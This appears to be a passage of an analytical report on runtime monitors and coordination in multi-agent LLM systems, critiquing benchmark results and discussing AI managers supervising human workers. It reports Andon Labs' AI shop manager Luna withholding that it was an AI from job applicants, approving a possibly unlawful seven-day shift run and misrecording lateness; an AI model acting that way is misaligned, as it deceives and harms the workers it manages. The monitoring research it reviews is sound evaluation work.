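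They then added SupervisorAgent to AWorld and OAgents and tested both on the 30 costly tasks. Unlike the original, the AWorld version has no length threshold and relies on the worker agent to call the supervisor, which AWorld's instructions require it to do while gathering information and reviewing its reasoning. The AWorld test therefore evaluates a different supervisor design under the same name.

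| AWorld version | Solved of 30 | Tokens per task | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 7 | 155K | 665K |
| With its own Guard Agent | 9 | 354K | 1,179K |
| With SupervisorAgent | 11 | 224K | 612K |

The paper's main figure for AWorld is a 36.5% token saving, but this compares SupervisorAgent with the Guard Agent, another supervisor. Compared with no guard, SupervisorAgent increased token use by about 45%. It therefore fails the break-even test here, but it can still be worthwhile because the team solved 11 tasks instead of 7 and used slightly fewer tokens per solved task.

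The supervised team solved 11 of the 30 tasks and the other team solved seven. This is the paper's most encouraging sign that supervision helps teams solve more tasks, but it is weak evidence. Even if the 11 included all seven that the other team solved, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided, in either direction, one time in eight.

The OAgents result is better evidence for a saving. Token use fell by 39%, from 531K to 322K per task, and the team solved 14 tasks both with and without the monitor. Regression to the mean is also less of a worry if the 30 tasks were the ones on which Smolagent used the most tokens, because bad luck in a Smolagent run is little evidence of bad luck in an OAgents run. But Lin and colleagues had to raise the length limit from 3,000 to 10,000 characters for OAgents, whose normal results are longer. Anyone adding the monitor to another team will probably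 have to adjust it too.

These results make it likely that SupervisorAgent saves tokens on teams that read long pages and repeat themselves. On a team that already uses few tokens, the supervisor adds to the total, so it is worth using only if it helps the team solve more tasks.

### Monitors tested in 2026

All the models in these experiments date from 2025. Newer models may waste fewer steps, which would leave fewer tokens to save. Or they may attempt longer tasks, where one mistake wastes more tokens. Nobody seems to have published a replication of SupervisorAgent on the models of late 2026. Several research groups have tested other monitors, with mixed results.

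Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *The Intervention Paradox*, using the same Smolagent framework and, in part, GAIA. They trained a small model to predict whether a run would fail. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the last action or added a warning. Given one failing and one successful example, the predictor ranked them correctly about 94% of the time. But on 30 GAIA tasks, interventions lowered the success rate of all three worker models, by 3 to 30 percentage points even at the best settings.

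The reason is that an intervention can rescue a failing run or ruin a good one. Let p be the failure rate without interventions, r the share of failing runs that interventions rescue, and d the share of successful runs that they ruin. The change in the success rate is

p·r − (1 − p)·d,

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). This is a break-even condition for tasks, to set beside the one for tokens. In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, the worker failed 89% of the time, interventions rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of successful ones. The threshold is 0.56/0.68, or about 82%, so interventions should help slightly, and they did. With a failure rate of 50%, the same interventions would cost 22 points.

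Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates on 50 to 100 tasks before using a monitor. This is sensible, but a team whose tasks almost all succeed will see few failures in a pilot that small. They also found that nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the worker was often already right. SupervisorAgent's checks for loops and excessive steps can't apply that early, which may be one reason it did less damage. Its hints are also more specific than a general warning, though that doesn't always make advice safer. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the warning with an explanation tailored to the run, one model's score on a question-answering benchmark rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, while another's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Both scored higher with no intervention.

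A monitor could do less harm by leaving errors alone when workers will fix them themselves. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 errors from agents using computers and websites, and built a method that predicts whether the agent will recover unaided. They recommend intervening mainly when it won't. SupervisorAgent, by contrast, always intervenes after an explicit error.

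Some monitors save tokens mostly by ending runs. *MCAIR* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's internal activations and corrects the model when its behaviour looks unfaithful. Token use fell by 33.0% with one model and 20.9% with another, partly because attempts ended earlier or were replaced by a short failure report. Users may well prefer that when a run was going to fail. *AgentStop* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for coding agents on consumer devices, where early stopping could cut wasted energy by up to 18–19% while losing less than 5% of the useful results.

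Early stopping can also do much more harm than good, even when S is practically zero. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor made of ordinary code, which gave up on a task after a second tool error or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. The monitor took about seven millionths of a second per run, but the number of correct answers fell from 144 to 41. Of the 186 tasks on which it gave up, the unmonitored agent got 86 right. Giving up at random would have lost fewer correct answers, about 56.

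Other monitors improved task success. *SkillSentry* (2026) checks whether agents follow written procedures, and raised average success from 62.6% to 77.7% across 15 procedures and four combinations of agent and model. Each test ran five times, so this gain is much less likely to be luck than the extra tasks completed with SupervisorAgent.

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PILOT in the Loop*, tested a supervisor that can redirect or stop a worker. The supervised system solved, on average, 71.6% of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 66.3% for Pi, the single coding agent it extends. With the model GLM-5.1, it had about 11 more successes than Pi over two runs of the benchmark, but Xiao and colleagues could trace only about three successes to the supervisor's corrections. Most of that gain must have come from something else, such as separate context windows or luck.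 With Kimi-K2.6, they traced about 13 successes to corrections, more than the whole gain of about eight.

Xiao and colleagues report that PILOT used 42.9% and 47.4% fewer tokens in later rounds of the same tasks than in earlier ones. The system repeated the tasks for 20 rounds after the first, saving useful procedures as it went. The figures count only the tokens the models wrote. They suggest that saved procedures reduce work on familiar tasks, but they don't show that a supervised team uses fewer tokens than an unsupervised one.

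*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) comes closest to SupervisorAgent's overall pattern. It tested three ways of sending written advice to a coding agent during a run. None consistently raised the share of solved tasks, but the advice saved tokens under several conditions.

The delay, at least, is avoidable. *Soteria* (2026) uses a code-based monitor to block actions that break formal rules. In a test on airline customer service with GPT-5.4-mini, the median step took about 1 second with the monitor and 2.5 seconds without it, because the agent spent less time recovering from mistakes. Such a monitor can't shorten a web page intelligently, so it can do only part of what SupervisorAgent does.

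### Tokens and people's time

Lin and colleagues' experiments included no human workers. If they had, token counts would have missed most of the cost. Suppose tokens cost $2 per million and the analyst on the client report costs $60 an hour. SupervisorAgent's average saving on GAIA would then be worth 31 cents per task, or about 19 seconds of the analyst's time. Having the analyst answer one unnecessary question from the monitor would cost more than that.

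The best evidence involving people comes from *Wink* (2026), which reports a live trial of a monitor for coding agents with working engineers. Tokens per session fell by 5.3%, and the engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. Sessions were 4.3% shorter, but this was not statistically significant. These effects are much smaller than most of the benchmark savings, though they come from ordinary work rather than a set of difficult questions.

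The engineers oversaw the agents rather than taking assignments alongside them, so the trial is only a partial guide to mixed teams. Ge and colleagues also point out that they analyzed recovery over only the 15 steps after each intervention, and that whether the agent finished the whole task properly must be measured separately. Engineers might step in less because the agent makes fewer mistakes, or because its mistakes have become harder to notice.

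## When central coordination is worth its cost

A runtime monitor can cut waste in a team of agents, as SupervisorAgent did on GAIA, but a single agent may waste less. A manager agent is worth having only if several workers outperform one by enough to justify the extra planning, messaging and merging of work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this on six benchmarks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They kept the models, tasks, tools and prompts the same and changed only how they organised the agents.

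### Five structures

A single agent does everything in one loop and can look back at all its earlier steps. The other structures divide the work among several agents.

In the independent structure, three agents work without a supervisor or any contact with each other, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised structure, a manager agent (the paper's "orchestrator") splits up the task, reads what three workers send back, and hands out more work for up to five rounds. The workers talk only to the manager. In the decentralised structure, three agents debate for three rounds and try to agree, with nobody in charge. The hybrid structure has a manager but also lets the workers exchange some messages directly. In a hybrid version of the client report, the data agent could warn the drafting agent about a doubtful figure without going through the manager.

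Comparing the independent and centralised structures shows what a manager adds overall, but not which part of the manager's job matters, because the centralised structure introduces planning, checking and merging all at once.

### How equal the compute was

Kim and colleagues ran nine models on four of the benchmarks and eight on the other two, each in all five structures, for a total of 260 configurations. They say they matched the maximum number of steps across structures, giving the single agent more rounds because it had no helpers. They report that every system averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per task.

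The paper's details don't fit this well. According to its appendix, a single agent could take at most 10 steps. The three workers under a manager could each take three steps in each of five rounds, for a total of 45, not counting the manager's own steps.

The token figures support the same conclusion. Across all benchmarks, the single agent solved 46.6% of tasks and the centralised team solved 46.3%, so with equal tokens they would have had almost the same number of successes per thousand tokens. The paper instead reports 67.7 for the single agent and 21.5 for the team, which implies that the team used about 3.1 times as many tokens. Perhaps the 4,800-token figure leaves out the messages between agents.

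If the teams did have more compute, their losses are more convincing than the paper suggests, and their gains are less so.

### Where a manager helped and where it hurt

The table gives average success rates, with changes relative to the single agent.

| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Centralised team | Change, centralised | Change, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
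| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% | −15% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% | +2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% | −70% |

The gain on financial analysis is far too large to be chance, but most of it didn't depend on a manager. Three agents with no contact reached about 55% and three agents in a debate reached 61%, compared with 63% for the centralised team. The manager therefore added between two and eight percentage points. The 63% is itself a little uncertain, because the paper's separate averages for the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models (79%, 74% and 64%) would give the centralised team 72%.

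The 19% loss on terminal tasks could be luck. Eight models tried 20 tasks each, so the difference is only about ten or eleven runs out of 160. The loss on planning is well supported, because each model tried 100 tasks and the success rate fell by half.

Kim and colleagues looked at the run records to find out why planning went so badly. In PlanCraft, an agent has to make a Minecraft item from the materials it holds. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six pieces of diorite onto the crafting grid, and crafts the wall. The centralised team split this work among three agents. One researched the recipe, although a lookup is instant, and another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's job, crafting the wall, was necessary.

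The same division of work made sense for the financial questions. A single agent searched the news about a merger, then the company's official filings, and used up its steps before getting far into either. The team had one agent on regulation and news, one on the filings and one on the effects on operations. None of them had to wait for the others, and the manager combined what they found.

The planning trace explains the wasted turns better than it explains the failures, since checking the inventory twice shouldn't stop anyone from crafting a wall. Kim and colleagues think that coordination used up tokens the agents needed for reasoning, but this is hard to reconcile with the team apparently having more tokens. Another possible cause is the limit of three steps per worker per round. The diorite wall takes exactly three steps, but a longer recipe might have had to continue in a later round,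 relying on the manager's account of how far the last worker got. Raising the limit would be an easy way to test this guess.

### What coordination costs

Coordination overhead is the extra work a team does compared with one agent on the same task:

O = (T_team − T_single) / T_single × 100%

T is the number of turns, meaning rounds of reasoning and response. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a centralised team took 27.7, so the overhead is (27.7 − 7.2)/7.2, or 285%. The overhead was 58% for independent agents, 263% for debate and 515% for the hybrid. Kim and colleagues applied each structure's average to every benchmark, so these figures don't show whether the Minecraft team took more turns than the finance team.

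To combine cost and success, the paper divides the success rate S by the relative number of turns:

E = S / (T / T_single)

On financial analysis, the single agent's efficiency equals its success rate, 0.349. The centralised team's efficiency is 0.631/(27.7/7.2), or 0.164. The team solved 81% more questions than the single agent but was less than half as efficient.

This result reflects the formula more than the team. A team that takes 3.85 times as many turns has to solve 3.85 times as many tasks to match the single agent's efficiency, which is impossible once the single agent solves more than 26% of them. The single agent solved more than that on all six benchmarks, so even a centralised team with a perfect score would have been less efficient on every one.

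It is more useful to calculate the cost of each additional correct answer. On the financial questions, the team used extra turns equal to about 2.85 single-agent runs per question and solved 28 more questions in every hundred. Each additional correct answer therefore required extra turns equal to about ten single-agent runs. An expert typically takes 15 to 30 minutes to answer one of the benchmark's questions, which would cost $15 to $30 at the client-report analyst's rate of $60 an hour. Assuming that a turn costs the same in both systems, the team would be worth its cost if a single-agent run cost less than about $1.50.

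The money could also go on running the single agent nearly four times, if somebody can pick out the right answer.

### Error amplification

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and a centralised team only 4.4 times. The first figure can't mean that a team without a supervisor fails 17 times as many tasks as a single agent, because the single agent already failed 53% of its tasks.

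The figures are trace-level estimates of how much extra work results from failures between agents. Kim and colleagues derived them from the tokens in the run records. For whole tasks, they estimate that a team's error rate is only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. Error rates calculated from the overall success rates give a ratio of 0.630/0.534, or 1.18, for independent agents and 1.01 for the centralised team. So a manager seems to prevent some failures that unconnected agents make, but the reduction is closer to one failure in seven than to a factor of four.

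The trace-level measure also gives independent agents the highest value for failures between agents, which is odd because they never contact each other and the paper's own error classification counts no coordination failures among them. In the statistical model, the measure had no detectable effect of its own on success (p = 0.658).

The classification of errors is better evidence of what a manager does. Agents failed to use something already established at a rate of 24.1% when they worked independently and 8.3% under a manager. An agent that reads everybody's results is well placed to catch such mistakes. The extra channels in hybrid teams caused other failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which occurred at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

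### The 45% ceiling

The paper's best-known finding is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This is plausible, since a team can't improve much on an agent that rarely fails, but the 45% threshold is much less certain than it looks.

The ceiling comes from a regression formula fitted to the 260 results. In the formula, adding agents changes success in proportion to 0.040 − 0.236·P, where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. This is zero when P is 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even with the other coefficient fixed, the ceiling could lie anywhere from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

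The claim that the ceiling is the study's most robust result also has a statistical problem. Results from the same benchmark resemble each other, so Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter test that allows for this. Under that test, the coefficient that produces the ceiling was not significant (p = 0.105). The coefficient for the single agent's success rate alone was significant (p = 0.004), but it is positive, which means only that, as expected, the other structures do well where one agent does well.

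The benchmark averages don't follow the rule closely either. On web research and terminal tasks, the single agent's success rate was well below 45%, and adding a manager brought no gain. On office tasks, the single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and debate still raised that to 66%. Kim and colleagues report that the rule held for 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark (94%) on the software and terminal benchmarks. But the regression includes those two benchmarks, so they are not a test on wholly new data.

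The formula has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, which means it accounts for about 37% of the variation in results held back from the fitting. A version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of overhead, redundancy and error amplification add very little. The full formula correctly predicts the best structure for 87% of held-back configurations, but these come from the same six benchmarks used to fit it. When Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer models doing web research, it wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid would be best.

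*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the 2026 journal version, calls the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle, which is fair. A team lead could use it as a reason to try one agent first, but not as a reason to add a manager whenever the agent scores 40%.

### The case for one agent

Some researchers doubt that teams have any inherent advantage. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that many reported gains come from unaccounted-for computation. A team usually generates more text than one agent, and generating more reasoning text tends to improve answers.

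They also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that agents in a team pass on. The messages come from the context, M = g(C), so they can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. In the notation of information theory, this is the data processing inequality:

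I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

An agent with the full context (C) could work out anything that an agent can work out from the messages (M), because it could write the same messages and then read them. The lowest possible error rate with C is therefore never higher than the lowest possible with M.

The proof assumes an ideal reader, but real models use long contexts badly. Tran and Kiela allow that if a single agent effectively sees only a degraded version of the context C, a team that filters and organises the material may do better. They predict that teams become competitive when the context is long or noisy, or when the team gets more compute.

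The experiment used questions that required linking several facts, such as the birthplace of the director of a particular film. It compared a single agent with five kinds of team, including a sequence of workers, a debate and an ensemble with a judge. Every system had the same budget of thinking tokens, which include intermediate reasoning but not prompts or final answers. The single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which is too little for useful reasoning.

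The single agent and the best team performed about equally, despite the word "outperform" in the paper's title. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best team, which used debate, averaged 38.0%. A tie is enough to support the argument, because one agent is easier to build. Of the studies discussed here, this one matched compute most carefully, though Tran and Kiela found that Google's interface for Gemini 2.5 didn't enforce the token budget reliably.

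Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which four agents had to reach a decision. The facts all four had pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few agents had the facts that pointed to the right one. Groups from most model families chose correctly in 17–36% of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. The exception was Claude Mythos 5, whose groups chose correctly about 85% of the time.

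The Anthropic result shows how much information a discussion can lose. It also shows that if the evidence starts out divided among the workers, a manager should collect the facts rather than the workers' opinions about them.

The inequality applies only when everything the workers say comes from a context that one agent could have had, which may not hold in a mixed team. The analyst on the client report knows things about the client that no file contains, so the analyst's message can add information that the agent's context lacks. Agents that search different sources also add information, at least until someone gives all of it to one agent. The argument is strongest against dividing up a problem that already fits in one agent's context.

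### The reply from teams without a manager

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that earlier evidence for teams is mixed, but argues that communication helps on long, open-ended problems where one agent's discovery can help the others make progress. The agents in the study had no roles or manager. Each started with a different approach, and they wrote their findings, failures and scores to a shared log. An agent was supposed to adopt another's approach only after seeing a clearly better result.

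The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a team of five agents solved 8.0% of the games on average, while the best of five independent agents solved 2.2%. It took 33 independent agents to match the team. On one game, all 64 single attempts failed, while the team succeeded in 65% of its runs.

Each agent had the same budget in both conditions, but the team of five used nearly twice as many output tokens as five independent agents, so Park and colleagues also compared results at each level of token use. Independent agents would have needed 4.9 times the team's tokens to match its final success rate. Below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, however, the independent agents did better, because the team had spent tokens on coordination and had few discoveries to share yet.

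The gain is real, but it came from only four of the 25 games, and Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now do well on the benchmark without this help. They also found no advantage over independent attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Unlike in the games, where clearing a level confirms progress, an agent on Terminal-Bench often can't tell whether a partial solution is any good.

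Their reply therefore supports using teams more than it supports using managers. It also depends on a budget large enough to get past the early losses. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jaques, 2026), search, learning from others and acting all drew on one token budget, and each agent pursued its own reward. Three language models earned less reward per token than solo learners. They explored too narrowly or ran out of tokens before acting.

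### Organising harder problems

In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) argue that asking whether to use one agent or many is too crude, because the same agents can succeed or fail depending on how they are organised. They propose a field called Agent Management Science, which would borrow ideas from research on human organisations and test them on AI agents.

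Their main example is a system for research-level mathematics. On 23 of the hardest problems in the ArXivMath collection, independent agents running GPT-6.1 Sol solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a team that worked in phases solved 78%. Lattimer and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call idea basins, in which collaborating agents tend to settle on one line of reasoning and stay there. The phased system keeps exploring alternatives and has a team check each promising answer.

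The percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 solved problems. A gain of five problems is modest evidence that either step helped. Even if each better organisation solved every problem the previous one had solved, chance would produce such a one-sided result one time in 16. The rise from 8 to 18 is much harder to attribute to luck.

The headline figures don't include the tokens each organisation used, so they don't answer Tran and Kiela's objection. Exploring more alternatives and checking each answer could easily take several times the compute. A mathematician who wants a proof may not care, but someone deciding whether to pay for organisation or for more attempts needs to know how much compute each one uses. In a second test, Lattimer and colleagues arranged the same ten agents as one group or as separate teams. The better arrangement depended on the task and gained up to 13 points.

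In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight kinds of web application. Tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose in larger teams. Wu and colleagues call eight agents the empirical optimum.

The optimum applies only to tokens per agent, since total tokens rose with every increase in team size. If one agent builds an application with 100,000 tokens and eight agents use 400,000, tokens per agent halve, but the customer pays four times as much for one application. The test didn't hold compute equal across team sizes, because token use was what it measured, and it didn't measure whether larger teams built better applications. The result shows where the number of tokens added by each extra agent starts to rise, but not how many agents to use.

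Wu and colleagues' test casts doubt on another of Kim and colleagues' formulas, in which the number of turns grows with roughly the 1.7th power of team size. The formula predicts 157 turns for a team of ten and implies that the cost per agent rises from the start, but it rests on averages for small teams. In the test, the cost per agent fell at first, perhaps because the fixed work of planning and design was spread over more engineers.

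A separate experiment compared a coordinator-led team with Claude Code on five applications. The team completed 85.7% of the required functions and Claude Code 82.0%, with almost equal recorded token use (7,437 per application for the team and 7,280 for Claude Code). The team was 34% slower, though one application caused most of the delay. With only five applications, the result is best read as a draw. The same design beat MetaGPT, an older framework for software teams, by 84% to 51%, but used four times as many tokens.

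### What to look at before adding a manager

The best guide to when central coordination helps is whether the parts of a task can go ahead without each other's results. Difficulty is a poor guide. Kim and colleagues gave financial analysis and Minecraft planning almost the same complexity score (0.407 and 0.419), yet adding a manager nearly doubled success on financial analysis and halved it on Minecraft planning. In *Language model teams as distributed systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) found more generally that the benefit of extra agents follows the laws that govern networks of computers, and that the task's structure limits this benefit.

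A team can estimate this limit from the task graph. The client report takes six hours of work, five of them on the critical path, so no manager could get it done more than 1.2 times as fast as one worker who did everything without waiting. Forty such reports for forty clients would have a much higher limit, because most of the work on each report is independent of the others.

Where the information is matters almost as much. If it all fits comfortably in one context, splitting it up creates handoffs that can only lose information. A manager is more useful when the sources are too long for one agent, or when people know things that aren't written down.

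It also helps to know how often one agent succeeds, and a trial on a few dozen tasks is a better way to find out than the 45% rule. The trial also shows what kinds of failures occur. A manager could help when an agent misses sources or forgets context. It is less likely to help when the agent chooses the wrong step, since the manager usually runs on a similar model.

If a task has a reliable test of progress, such as a cleared level or a checked proof, a team can build on its best partial result, and a shared log may be enough to coordinate the work without a manager. If there is no such test, the manager has to judge the workers' results, and the quality of that judgement limits the benefit of central coordination.

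The number of tools is a weaker guide to when coordination helps than Kim and colleagues suggest. They conclude that coordination hurts most on tasks with many tools, but the coefficient they cite has the opposite sign. In their formula, more efficient structures do relatively worse as the number of tools grows, and the single agent is the most efficient structure. The averages don't support their conclusion either, because the centralised team did about as well as the single agent on office tasks with 16 tools and worse on terminal tasks with two.

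A team that adds a manager should probably spend its money on the workers first. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams, strong workers under a weak manager did better than weak workers under a strong manager, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. The differences were only two to five points, but they are consistent with the modest benefit of an expensive manager in ClawArena-Team. The manager can also assign work in a single round, which worked well for completing goals in MA-Gym and avoids much of the overhead of five rounds.

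For one client's quarterly report, a sensible arrangement is a single agent that fetches the figures, draws the charts and writes the text, pausing at a fixed point for the analyst to add an interpretation. The steps are the same every quarter, so ordinary code can schedule them without using any tokens. A manager agent starts to make sense when the firm has dozens of reports in progress, several analysts with changing schedules, and clients who change their minds.

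## People as workers under an AI supervisor

A firm with dozens of client reports in progress might let a manager agent assign work to both its analysts and its AI workers. The software can treat an analyst as a callable service, like a database, so the manager agent sends a request, waits for the answer and carries on. Or it can treat the analyst as a teammate, who can reply that the request is based on a mistake or that a colleague should handle it. The callable service is easier to build because agents can already call tools.

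### A person as a callable tool

*Human Tool*, a framework that researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere published in February 2026, takes the first approach. It describes people to an AI agent in the style of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for telling a language model which tools it has and how to use them.

The first step is to profile the person's capabilities (such as judgement, creativity or the ability to visit a place), information (expertise, private knowledge and preferences) and authority. Authority covers which decisions need the person's approval and what the AI may be told. For the client report, the profile might record that the analyst can interpret retail sales, knows this client's history, must approve any statement about future sales, and will not pass on what the client says in confidence.

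The AI then splits the goal into smaller and smaller tasks and decides for each one whether to do it alone or call the person. It calls the person when the task needs an ability it lacks, information it cannot get, or a permission it does not have. For the client report, the AI would draw the charts itself and ask the analyst to explain the jump in third-quarter sales.

The last step is the conversation, in which the AI explains the goal, asks its questions, clears up any misunderstanding, and confirms the result. Its instructions also recommend casual language, encouragement, humour and emoji, which may not suit an analyst with a deadline.

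The researchers tested this on 32 people aged 21 to 35, using two systems that both ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In one system, the AI led the work and called on the person. In the other, the person led and used the AI as an assistant. Half the people planned trips and half outlined stories. Everyone did two 15-minute tasks, one with each system, in a balanced order.

| Measure | AI leads and calls the person | Person leads and uses the AI |
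|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of travel plans | 86.7% | 72.7% |
| Story quality, graded by a model | 68.4 | 58.6 |
| Story comparisons won, judged by 20 people | 61.1% | 37.1% |
| Mental effort on stories (lower is easier) | 70.6 | 87.9 |

The gains are large for such a small study, and differences of this size would rarely arise by chance. The paper reports a 14.35% gain in story quality, but its averages give 16.8%. Mental effort on the travel task also fell, though not significantly. The paper reports only the significant results from a long list of questionnaires, so its favourable ratings deserve less weight than the accuracy figures.

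The cause of the gains is less clear. The AI that led the work also had a profile of the participant and detailed instructions for asking questions, so a person-led assistant that asked equally good questions might have closed much of the gap. The researchers also did not test the AI working alone. That matters because they started from a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that adding people often lowers performance where the AI is the stronger partner.

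The participants were also more like clients than workers. On the travel task, the AI asked mainly about preferences and trade-offs, where the participant's answer is right by definition. An analyst can give wrong answers, because the questions are about someone else's business and the work is for someone else's client. The 15-minute sessions were also too short for participants to get tired, fall ill or be needed by another client.

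### A person as a teammate

The framework accounts for people refusing or negotiating, but the AI decides when to call on them and keeps control of the plan. Some participants felt "carried along" by the AI's guidance, and the researchers suggest adding checkpoints where people can take more control.

Suppose the manager agent asks the analyst for two paragraphs on the upward trend in the client's sales, but one large order accounts for the whole increase. An analyst working as a callable tool writes the paragraphs, while one working as a teammate replies that there is no trend and the section should be cut. The manager's request didn't allow for the teammate's reply, even though it is far more useful to the partner.

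The software would need only modest changes to allow such replies. It could accept three responses besides an answer: a refusal, a different delivery time, and an objection to the task itself. It could then pause the affected part of the plan until the manager agent changes the assignment or passes the objection to the partner. The partner needs to see unresolved objections directly, because otherwise the agent that made a mistake would also decide whether the complaint about it has merit.

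A team that debates every request will miss its deadlines. It is better to treat the analyst as a callable tool when the question is quick and factual, such as whether the client's financial year ends in December. But when the firm is paying for the analyst's judgement, as it is with interpretation, it would be wasteful to stop the analyst from judging the question too.

### What changes when the worker is human

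People answer at unpredictable times. An AI worker usually replies or returns an error within minutes, while the analyst's three-hour task may take three hours or wait until tomorrow because another client called. If the analyst delivers by Thursday evening eight times in ten but misses the Friday deadline one time in twenty, the average looks fine, but the manager should still plan for the late case, for example by asking on Wednesday whether the analyst will be free. A monitor also has to treat a person's silence differently from software's usual practice of resending a request that gets no reply, because a person who receives the same message four times in an hour will soon stop reading the messages.

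The manager doesn't know much of what a person knows, so it cannot tell in advance what to ask. "What explains the third quarter?" is a better assignment than "Is this a trend?" because it allows an answer that the manager did not think of. Some of the person's knowledge is also confidential. If a client has told an analyst about plans to close a branch, the analyst can take this into account when giving advice but cannot write it in a message log that every agent reads. A monitor that compares the analyst's text with the spreadsheet will then find a claim that the spreadsheet doesn't support, and it should ask the analyst about the claim before changing anything.

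Fatigue often makes the most skilled worker the wrong choice. If forty client reports each need three hours of interpretation, the work takes 120 hours, or three full working weeks. A manager that matches each task to the best-qualified person, as the assign-all manager did with MA-Gym's simulated humans, could send all forty to one analyst. The analyst would probably handle the last few less carefully, and the finished files wouldn't show it. A fixed limit on hours, written in code, protects against this better than a model that guesses from messages how tired somebody is.

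People also have a right to refuse some work. An analyst might decline a task because of illness, a holiday, a conflict of interest or a moral objection, and may not have to give the software a reason. If the manager agent records each refusal as a failure, it will gradually send the work to whoever never refuses. It would be safer to tell the agent only that the analyst is unavailable and let a person deal with the reason.

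Finally, monitoring a person collects personal data. A log of the analyst's every step, including each file opened and each pause, could reveal an illness or a child's school hours, while the same log for an agent is ordinary engineering data. The monitor needs very little of this, because it can check the finished interpretation against the figures and the request without recording how the analyst spent the afternoon.

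The data an AI supervisor uses can make its assignments unfair without anyone intending it. The profiles in *Human Tool* come from people's ratings of themselves, so a modest analyst might get fewer assignments than a confident one of equal ability. Learning from past work would not necessarily correct this, because someone who gets few assignments has few chances to prove the profile wrong. A firm could check for this by comparing who gets which work and giving some tasks to people the supervisor would not have chosen.

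### Andon Market

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, has put an AI supervisor in charge of human employees. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, at $7,500 a month according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. It then gave Luna, the AI manager behind the August dismissal, $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent in each of the company's businesses, with sub-agents for jobs such as purchasing and customer messages, so Luna manages a mixed team of people and AI agents.

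Andon Market, a shop managed by an AI called Luna, opened in April 2026. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and it watches the shop through security cameras, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. Some applicants got an offer after a single short call, which co-founder Lukas Petersson told Good Morning America could last as little as three minutes. Luna did not always say it was an AI unless an applicant asked, because it predicted that saying so would put off good candidates. This undermines the right to refuse an AI boss, since applicants may not know they would have one.

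Luna failed to schedule anyone for the second day and had to email the staff to find somebody who could come in, Moneywise reports. It later approved a seven-day run of shifts that may have broken California labour law, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. TechFeed also reports Andon Labs' figures for Luna and Mona, an agent that runs the company's café in Stockholm. The two agents approved all 26 requests for leave and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals.

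Before the dismissal in August, Luna had written a staff handbook that called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and possible dismissal if the lateness continued. One employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Once, when the employee was working alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late. Luna gave some warnings and arranged extra training, but formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. *A real-life Terminator* (The Star, 2026) quotes a post by Andon Labs saying that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory.

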